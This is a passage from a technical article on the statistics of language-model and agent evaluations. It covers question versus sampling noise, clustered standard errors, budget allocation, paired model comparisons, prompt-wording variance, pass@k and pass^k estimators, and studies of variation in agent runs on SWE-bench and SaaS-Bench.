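Suppose the evaluator draws *n* prompts independently and runs each one *K* times. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the rate on prompt *i* and σ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup> for the variance of a single run on it, which is *x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*) for grades of 0 or 1. The average grade on a prompt can differ from the overall rate for two reasons. The prompt may be harder or easier than most, which contributes a variance of Var(*x*), the question noise. And *K* runs only estimate the prompt's own rate, which contributes σ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K*, the sampling noise. The second error averages zero whichever prompt the evaluator has drawn, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over *n* independent prompts then divides the total by *n*:

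$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more runs per prompt reduce only the second.

Two extreme cases with an overall failure rate of 1% show the difference. In the first, the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest, so a second run on any prompt repeats the first result. In the second, every prompt has a failure rate of exactly 1%, so there is no question noise, and 100 runs on one prompt estimate the overall rate as well as one run on each of 100 prompts. An evaluator who runs each prompt only once can't tell these cases apart, because for grades of 0 or 1, the variance between prompts and the variance within prompts always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall rate.

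Miller applies this to the evenly spread rates of his first temperature example, where Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E[σ<sup>2</sup>] is 1/6. The table gives the reduction in variance from repeated runs, with standard errors in percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions. The last column shows the result of using the same number of runs on new questions, with one run each.

| Runs per question | Reduction in variance | Standard error, 1,000 questions | Standard error, same runs on new questions |
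|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 0.91 | – |

The second run removes a third of the single-run variance, while the fifth and sixth together remove only an eighteenth. No number of runs can remove more than two thirds, because the question noise remains. Miller advises against adding runs once E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/*K* is much smaller than Var(*x*). With the same spread of rates, the two plans for 6,000 runs have standard errors of about 0.65 and 2.9 points.

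### Answers that are not independent

Running each of 1,000 questions ten times gives 10,000 answers, but they aren't 10,000 independent observations. If the first answer to a question is wrong, the question is probably hard, and the other nine answers are more likely to be wrong too. In Miller's case, the formula for 10,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 0.5 points, when the correct figure is 1.0. In general, pooling the answers understates the variance by a factor of

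$$1 + (K-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of a single run's variance that comes from question noise. Here ρ is 1/3 and *K* is 10, so the factor is 4 and the pooled interval is half as wide as it should be.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs on each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the *n* averages, whose spread already includes both kinds of noise. The four prompts discussed earlier had estimated rates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 from 100 runs each, and the standard error of their average was about 0.018 when it covered only sampling noise. Computed from the four averages, it is about 0.11, though this figure is rough because it comes from only four prompts.

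Questions can also depend on each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With *s<sub>i</sub>* for the score on question *i* and *c* for a group of related questions, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

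The inner sum adds the differences between each score in a group and the overall average. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, these differences tend to have the same sign, so their squared total is large. If the scores are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error.

Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models:

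| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 DROP questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but clustering hardly matters there, so an evaluator has to calculate the correction for each test. Adding questions about the same passages would improve precision little on DROP, for the same reason that rerunning the same question improves it little once question noise dominates.

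### A fixed test or new questions

The interval should include question noise only if the claim is about more than the questions on the test. A driving examiner who publishes every question in advance may only care how well a candidate answers those questions. In that case the questions are fixed, and the variance is E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/(*nK*). Most evaluators use a test to learn about a wider ability, so they need the full formula.

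Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much wider a score's uncertainty interval is for new programming problems than for the ones tested. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that judges solutions automatically, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompt templates. On the more detailed template, GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of problems on average. The 95% interval for that score is 4.1 percentage points wide for these 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent gives a width of 8.6 points, which is wrong in both cases. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

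NIST, the US government's standards institute, addressed the same confusion in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, NIST defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across a wider population of similar questions. NIST says evaluators often report a plain average without making clear which they mean.

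NIST compares plain averages with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple mixed model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a number for the AI system and a number for the question, and the question numbers come from a normal distribution. Fitting the model to the results estimates each question's difficulty and how much difficulty varies. In simulations and in tests of 22 commercial language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that mixed models could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and quantify the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. The extra efficiency comes from assumptions about how difficulty varies, and NIST's favourable results are for well-specified mixed models. An evaluator with hundreds of independent questions can get a valid interval from the per-question averages without those assumptions.

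### The cost of a new prompt

New prompts may be cheap or expensive. A company with millions of logged conversations can draw another prompt for almost nothing, but a new programming problem needs an author and reliable tests. Let a new prompt cost *c<sub>q</sub>* and a run cost *c<sub>s</sub>*. With a budget of *B*, the evaluator can afford *n* = *B*/(*c<sub>q</sub>* + *Kc<sub>s</sub>*) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula gives

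$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)(c_q + K c_s)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *K*. One is *K* *c<sub>s</sub>* Var(*x*), which grows with *K*, and the other is *c<sub>q</sub>* E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/*K*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_s} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)}}$$

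In Miller's case the variance ratio is 2. If a prompt costs as much as eight runs, the best *K* is √(8 × 2) = 4. With a budget equal to the cost of 12,000 runs, the evaluator can afford 1,000 prompts with four runs each, which gives a standard error of 1.12 points. With the same budget, two or eight runs per prompt would give 1.18 points, so the exact choice isn't critical. A single run on each of 1,333 prompts would give 1.37 points.

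If prompts are free, the formula gives zero, and the evaluator should use the minimum of one run per prompt. More generally, comparing *K* = 1 with *K* = 2 shows that one run on more prompts is better whenever

$$\frac{c_q}{c_s} < \frac{2\,\text{Var}(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

In Miller's case, one run per prompt is best whenever a new prompt costs less than one run. In Zhou and colleagues' data, where E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/Var(*x*) was about 0.28, a second run is worthwhile only if a new problem costs more than about seven runs. Five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

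These calculations are about the precision of the overall rate. An evaluator who also wants to know which prompts fail, or how the variance divides, needs at least two runs on some prompts. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. When nobody can write more prompts of the same kind, as with many published tests, the only way to improve precision is to repeat the existing ones.

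### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often want to know whether one model is better than another, or whether an update has made a model worse. Giving both models the same prompts removes much of the question noise from the difference between their scores, because a hard prompt tends to lower both.

Suppose a company runs an old and a new version of a support agent once on each of 200 tasks. The old version fails 30 and the new one 20, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two versions had received different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose 18 of the tasks defeat both versions, 12 defeat only the old one, and 2 defeat only the new one. The 18 shared failures don't affect the difference, so the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the improvement is 2.7 standard errors.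 If the versions had shared only 5 failures, with the same totals, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and using the same tasks would hardly have helped.

For models A and B, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x_A)+\text{Var}(x_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_A^2]}{K_A}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_B^2]}{K_B}\right)$$

The first three terms are the paired question noise, which is small if the same prompts are hard for both models. The last two are the paired sampling noise, which pairing doesn't reduce because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the variation in the other's. Repeated runs can therefore matter much more when comparing two models than when scoring one.

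Miller uses this formula to plan tests. Suppose both models have evenly spread rates with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. The test would need 969 questions without any sampling noise, about 3,900 with one run per question, and about 1,260 with ten runs per question. On a test with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

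### Wang's measurements

Miller's examples of planning a comparison use invented numbers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise on real tests, mostly of mathematics and programming. Wang collected millions of graded answers and compared every pair of models on each test, over 100,000 pairs, except those whose scores were too far apart for the difference to be in doubt. Each model gave about 1,000 answers per question on some tests, such as the mathematics test MATH500, but only one on others, such as SWE-bench. One answer per question is enough to measure the total noise but not each kind separately.

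With a few runs per question, the averages vary partly because of sampling noise, so their variance overstates the question noise. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract an estimate of E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/*K*. In Wang's check on MATH500 with five answers per question, estimates of paired question noise without this correction were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error, because it is the same on average for each one.

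Wang also criticises running a whole test several times and reporting the spread of the total scores, and names the agent test Terminal-Bench as an example. The spread reflects only sampling noise, since the questions are the same each time. It is also a poor estimate of that noise, because it leaves out how answers vary on individual questions.

Wang's main finding is that paired sampling noise usually exceeds paired question noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from sampling noise. The practical effect is clearest for HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions. The table shows roughly how large the difference in accuracy between two models must be to be statistically significant when both are about 50% accurate. Averaging here means running each question enough times to remove most of the sampling noise.

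| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about a quarter, because each reduces only one of the two sources of noise. Using both lowers it by two thirds or more.

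Wang found a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many tests, the paired standard error with one run per question is close to √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error of one model's score. For two models that score about 70% on a test of 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could well be noise. The rule fails for multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing. Wang tested it only on questions with right and wrong answers and did not correct for clusters.

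Averaging can also make very small differences statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A answers each question correctly 60% of the time and model B 61% of the time. With enough runs, the evaluator can be sure that B is better, but the gap may still be too small to matter.

### The limit on what repetition can buy

Zhou and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about repetition. Even unlimited runs can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most

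$$\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)} = 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

They call this the variance ceiling. Miller's evenly spread rates give a ceiling of 3. In the LeetCode data, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34 over the 14 models run under consistent settings. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval by about 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

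The ceiling was low because, on average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none. If the per-prompt rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, then E[σ<sup>2</sup>]/Var(*x*) equals *a* + *b*. For evenly spread rates, *a* = *b* = 1 and the ratio is 2. Wang found that a beta distribution with *a* + *b* = 1 fitted the data well. Zhou and colleagues fitted parameters of only 0.17 and 0.11 for GPT-4.1, which puts its success rates on most problems very near 0% or 100%.

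The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues asked how precisely a score predicts one model's performance on new problems, so their estimate includes all the noise from the choice of questions. Wang compared two models on the same questions, which cancels much of that noise.

In the LeetCode results, the variance ceilings are 1.29 for GPT-4.1 and 1.20 for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhou and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two models' rates on individual problems, but 0.9 would be plausible for such similar models. At that correlation, the question noise in the difference would fall to about 0.039 per problem, while the sampling noise from one run of each model would be about 0.096. The ceiling for the comparison would be about 3.4, so repetition could cut the interval nearly in half. Sampling noise would exceed question noise at any correlation above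 about 0.76.

Temperature explains some of the difference too. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for models with an adjustable temperature, and warn that the ceiling could be higher at 0.6 to 1.0, the range common in studies of repeated attempts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise dominated at 0.2 and sampling noise at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. This matches Miller's argument that lowering the temperature can turn sampling noise into question noise.

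Repeating each problem doesn't guarantee a clear ranking, though. When Zhou and colleagues compared models on the same problems, using all five runs, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were still too close to separate at the 95% level. With only 99 problems, noise from the choice of questions can hide a difference of a few points, even in a paired comparison.

### Variation from wording

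The formulas so far treat each prompt as having one wording. Changing "Answer the following question" to "Please answer this question", or labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, can change a model's rate too. If the evaluator tries *m* wordings of the instructions on all *n* questions, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(w)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{nmK}$$

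where Var(*w*) is the variance of the whole-test score between wordings. (This leaves out the possibility that some wordings suit some questions especially well.) With a single wording, *m* is 1, and more questions don't reduce the second term at all. Suppose the standard deviation between wordings is 2 percentage points. A test with one wording and one run of each question then has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 1,000 questions in Miller's case, and still about 2.1 with 10,000. Drawing a new wording at random for each question would bring the standard error for 1,000 questions back down to about 1.6, at no extra cost in runs.

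This only matters for claims about more than one wording. A company that always uses the same template should test that template, which is part of the policy. But if users write their own instructions, a score from one template reflects only one of many possible wordings.

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the number of wordings. The evaluator runs a cheap reference model on many wordings, such as 100, and computes the average score. They then take random subsets of different sizes and find the smallest size at which the subset's average is nearly always within 1 percentage point of the full average. The variance of the scores must meet a similar condition.

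They applied the recipe to five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two multiple-choice tests and one test of short factual answers. Scores varied with wording on all three tests, and the models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could choose a wording to favour a particular ranking. The number of wordings needed depended on both the test and the model. A small Llama model needed at least as many as a larger one, so an evaluator could use the small model to find a sufficient number for the larger one with less computation.

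Some of the variation in these scores has causes other than wording. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, so its scores would differ between runs even with the same wording. On the factual test, each rewording came with a new random selection of 1,000 questions out of about 4,000. At an accuracy of 40%, that alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The recipe also compares each subset with the 100 wordings it came from, so the difference has to fall to zero as the subset approaches 100. Large subsets therefore look like more accurate estimates for all possible wordings than they are.

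*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of wording from sampling noise more cleanly by repeating every prompt. The researchers asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each version. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response.

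| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The large share for prompts in the originality column comes mostly from the five of the ten versions that used a different strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations, which included a paraphrase and a version with spelling mistakes, gave about the same originality as the original prompt. With only minor variations, the share for prompts would have been much smaller. One minor variation, a request to avoid titles and colons, still reduced the number of ideas and made them more repetitive.

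The share of variation due to repeated runs also depends on the measure. Responses contained about 48 ideas on average, and each response's originality score is the average over its ideas, which removes much of the randomness. An evaluator who scored single ideas would see far more variation between runs. Haase and colleagues tested only one creative task, so their results don't contradict the finding that formatting can shift accuracy by a point or two on a multiple-choice test.

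### Choosing which prompts get more runs

An evaluator can run some prompts more times than others. For a fixed set of prompts, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It makes the number of runs on each prompt proportional to the prompt's weight times σ<sub>*i*</sub>, the standard deviation of its outcomes. Among prompts with equal weights, those with rates near 50% get the most runs, and those with rates near 0% or 100% get the fewest.

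The gain over an equal split can be small. For the four equally weighted prompts with rates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the best division of 400 runs is about 65, 65, 120 and 150, which reduces the sampling standard error from 0.0178 to 0.0167. The evaluator also doesn't know the rates in advance. If five pilot runs on a prompt produce no failures, the estimated σ<sub>*i*</sub> is zero, and a simple version of the method would never run that prompt again, although its failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

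In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) look for failures among these prompts. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test, five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then ran every prompt another 150 times to find failures the first five runs had missed.

| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
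|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, since the separate set of 150 runs per prompt gave almost the same figure. But the five runs missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could give an unsafe answer, and more than two thirds of those for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in Qwen's first five runs, 790 produced at least one in the later 150.

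To predict which clean prompts would fail later, the researchers trained a classifier on the results of the first five runs. Its inputs were simple features of the prompt's text, such as length and reading difficulty, and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They scored each prompt with a version of the classifier trained without that prompt or any others with the same intent. Among the 10% of clean prompts ranked riskiest, 40.8% later failed for Qwen, 2.54 times the 16.0% rate among all clean prompts. For Gemma, 7.1% later failed, 1.87 times the 3.8% rate among all clean prompts.

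An evaluator could run only the riskiest 10% of clean prompts another 150 times. For Qwen, this would take about 74,000 extra runs instead of 738,000 and find a quarter of the hidden failures. Ranking clean prompts by their similarity in meaning to prompts that had already failed was much simpler and did nearly as well, with an improvement of 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma.

The grader may have affected these results. Its verdicts matched a human's on 80% of 200 answers, and the human judged about a fifth of the flagged answers to be acceptable. One false alarm in 150 runs is enough to count a safe prompt as a hidden failure. False alarms can't have been common on most prompts, because about 96% of Gemma's clean prompts had no flags in any of the 150 later runs. But they could be frequent on particular kinds of prompt, in which case the classifier may have partly learned to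 predict the grader's mistakes.

Even at its best, the method left about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures outside the top 10%, so a low risk score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that the failure rate among the selected prompts isn't an estimate for the whole set, because the classifier selected risky prompts. An evaluator can keep the equal number of runs on every prompt to estimate the overall rate, and use the targeted runs only to find failures.

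## Repeated attempts and long agent runs

The same success rate per run may be fine for one use and useless for another, so evaluators often report two measures that take repetition into account. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can ask a coding agent for five patches and keep one that passes the tests. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. It suits a shop whose refund agent gets one attempt with each customer and has to be right every time.

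If each run on a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

To score a whole test, the evaluator calculates each measure for every task and averages the results. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the average success rate, which most papers call pass@1.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, trace pass@k to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and the usual way of estimating it to Chen and colleagues (2021). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, credit the other, newer measure to Yao and colleagues, who built a test of agents that use tools and talk to users.

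### Estimating both measures from the same runs

Squaring an agent's observed success rate gives a biased estimate of pass^2. Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* = 3 of *m* = 10 attempts at a task, which gives an estimate of 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09. If the true success rate is 0.3, then pass^2 is 0.09, but the squared estimates from many ten-run tests would average 0.111. This is because an overestimate of the success rate raises the squared result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The corresponding estimate of pass@5 is biased downward, averaging 0.76 when the true value is 0.83.

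The unbiased method is to compute the share of all pairs of recorded runs in which both succeed. Any two of the ten runs are independent attempts, so the chance that both succeed is *p*<sup>2</sup>. The expected share is therefore also *p*<sup>2</sup>, even though the pairs overlap. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the three successful runs form 3 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067.

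The same argument works for groups of any size *k* up to *m*. Counting the groups with no success gives pass@k, and counting the groups with only successes gives pass^k:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The ratio in the first formula is the chance of picking *k* failures in a row from the pool without putting any back. For five attempts it is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.917.

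These estimates are rough for a single task. One success in ten samples gives a pass@5 of 0.5, and two give 0.78. Most tests average over hundreds of tasks, which evens out random errors but would not remove a bias that shifts every task's estimate in the same direction.

The method doesn't work for more attempts than the evaluator recorded. With *m* runs, the expected value of any estimate based on *c* is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *m*, while pass^k has degree *k*, so no unbiased estimate exists when *k* is larger than *m*. Schaeffer and colleagues study up to 10,000 attempts per problem and use an estimator that needs more than *k* samples of each problem.

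A set of *m* runs cannot resolve success rates below 1/*m*, because the lowest non-zero rate it can produce is one success in *m*. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time will fail ten runs in a row about 90% of the time. The task then looks impossible, but the agent would probably solve it at least once in 100 runs. Likewise, an agent that fails 1% of the time will usually succeed in all of ten runs, but probably not in all of 100.

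### Two policies with the same success rate

Policy A has a 30% chance of solving each task in a single attempt. Policy B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.3.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| pass^5 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

Allowing five attempts nearly triples the share of tasks that policy A solves at least once, but doesn't change the share for policy B. But once a user finds a task that B can do, they can rely on B to do it again, whereas A almost never solves any task five times in a row.

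These are the two extremes. Any policy with a pass@1 of 0.3 has a pass@5 between 0.30 and 0.83 and a pass^5 between 0.002 and 0.30. Where it falls depends on how much the success rate varies from task to task, which is the question noise of the previous section. The two are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{pass}^{\wedge}2 - (\text{pass@}1)^2$$

Here *x* is the success rate on a task, and its variance across tasks is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 for policy A and 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 for policy B. Reporting pass^2 along with pass@1 therefore shows readers how the variance of a single run divides into question noise and sampling noise.

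### When a reliable checker is available

pass@k suits a use with a reliable checker, such as a good set of software tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The user can generate *k* answers and keep a correct one if there is one. It also suits some questions about misuse. If "success" means that the model gives instructions for an attack, and the attacker can tell whether the instructions work, then pass@k is the attacker's chance of getting them within *k* tries.

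Without a checker, extra attempts produce more answers but no way to choose between them. In that case, pass@1 is the right measure for a single job, and pass^k is right if the agent has to do the same job *k* times without a mistake. A refund agent with a 95% success rate on a standard request has about a 60% chance of handling all ten of ten such requests correctly.

Many real checkers fall in between. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct patch and also 10% of the wrong ones, and the programmer keeps the first patch it accepts. The probability that this patch is correct is

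$$\frac{p}{p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

That is 81% for an agent with a 30% success rate per attempt, but only 9% for one with a 1% success rate. The second agent's pass@300 is 95%, so 300 attempts would very probably include a correct patch, but the programmer would usually have accepted a wrong one long before reaching it. A high pass@k at a large *k* is little evidence that a product will work well unless the checker's false-positive rate is well below the agent's success rate.

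### How agent runs diverge

Each token depends on all the text before it, so a one-word difference early in two runs can affect everything the model writes later. For an agent, the difference can also lead to a different action, after which the environment returns a different result. From that point the model has different information in each run, so even a model that always responded identically to the same context would behave differently.

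In one example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice on a task in Django, a framework for building websites. They set the temperature to zero, where small numerical differences can still change a token. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run treated one file as the right one and searched only there, while the second searched a whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second solved the task.

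Runs usually diverge very early. With a scaffold called nano-agent, two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the median was token 9 at its usual temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues argue that these small early differences grow into different strategies and outcomes. This is plausible, and the Django runs illustrate it well, but an early split by itself shows little because there are many harmless ways to phrase a first sentence. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks with nano-agent at temperature 1.0. At that success rate, two independent runs must, on average, get the same result on at least 57% of tasks, so most pairs end the same way despite splitting almost immediately.

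To find out whether a particular split mattered, an evaluator could continue each version 50 times from token 94. If 60% of the runs succeeded after one wording and 20% after the other, the split marked a change in the agent's chance of success. If both versions succeeded 40% of the time, the outcome depended on something later. This method is also useful for studying a striking failure, because it locates the point where the run went from likely to succeed to likely to fail.

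### Errors that carry forward

An early mistake can do more damage in a long task, where later steps depend on it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 web applications, such as accounting and customer databases. Most tasks took over 100 actions. An agent resolves a task only if it passes all of the task's checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average checkpoint score of 43.9%, but resolved only 3.8% of the tasks.

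Shi and colleagues explain the gap with the formula *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, which gives the probability that an agent passes all *N* checkpoints if it passes each one independently with probability *p*. Twelve checkpoints at 95% each give 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 54%. The formula has the same form as pass^k, with checkpoints in place of runs.

The formula is a helpful warning, but the checkpoints aren't independent, as one of the paper's cases shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for a company. It also entered a contact person's name, and the software saved the customer as an individual. The agent then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong kind of record. Fifty-two actions later, it looked at a balance report that showed both names and took this as confirmation that everything was in order. The missing company record was worth only 1 of 33 points, but the agent lost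 10 in total because other checks depended on that record.

When failures cluster like this, or when some tasks are much easier than others, complete successes are more common than the formula predicts. If checkpoints were independent, a model that passed each one 43.9% of the time would resolve about 0.03% of tasks with only ten checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 4 out of 106, or about 3.8%. The comparison is approximate because the checkpoint score is weighted, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. An evaluator who wants the success rate for whole tasks should therefore measure whole runs instead of multiplying the success rates of the steps.

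Shi and colleagues also gave four models three attempts at each task, which raised the overall score by about 8 points. They call the result pass@3, but they averaged the best partial score on each task, so it isn't comparable with a pass@3 that measures the probability of solving a task.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this variation affects an agent's test score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, with automatic tests to check whether the agent has fixed the fault. They ran three open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, so the scores don't represent the best agents of 2026. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. Ten runs of all 500 problems in each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories.

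Within a configuration, the lowest and highest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. If a team runs the test once and reports an improvement of 2 or 3 points, the improvement may just be due to chance. The gap between the lowest and highest scores tends to grow with the number of runs, and for ten draws from a normal distribution it averages about three standard deviations. The standard deviations, which don't tend to grow with more runs, were between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

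Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable. For all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as high as at the recommended temperature. A standard deviation computed from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so this doesn't prove that temperature zero adds noise, but it isn't evidence that it removes much either.

Greedy decoding changed some scores a great deal. With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 19.2% at temperature zero. For Devstral-2 the difference was less than a point. Changing the scaffold could have a larger effect. At its recommended temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The two scaffolds differ in several ways, including a limit of 500 tool calls per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. This 29-point gap between two policies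 with the same weights is far larger than any difference between repeated runs.

For two of the agents, the table compares the measured values with what they would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every problem, as policy A does.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@5 with equal chances | pass^5 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
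| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both agents fall well between the extremes. DeepSWE-preview solved about half of the problems at least once in five attempts, but fewer than a sixth every time. Retrying helped it much less than a calculation from pass@1 alone would suggest, because it rarely or never solved many of the problems. It also solved its best problems much more reliably than that calculation would suggest.

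Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. Neither is a limit on what the agent can do, because pass@10 would be higher than pass@5 and pass^10 lower than pass^5. Consistency seems to depend on the combination of model and scaffold. The researchers read the narrower gaps for Devstral-2 as a sign that stronger models solve problems more consistently, but Devstral-2 also had the study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, in R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

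The paper also works out how many times to run the test in order to detect a true difference Δ between two agents, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs:

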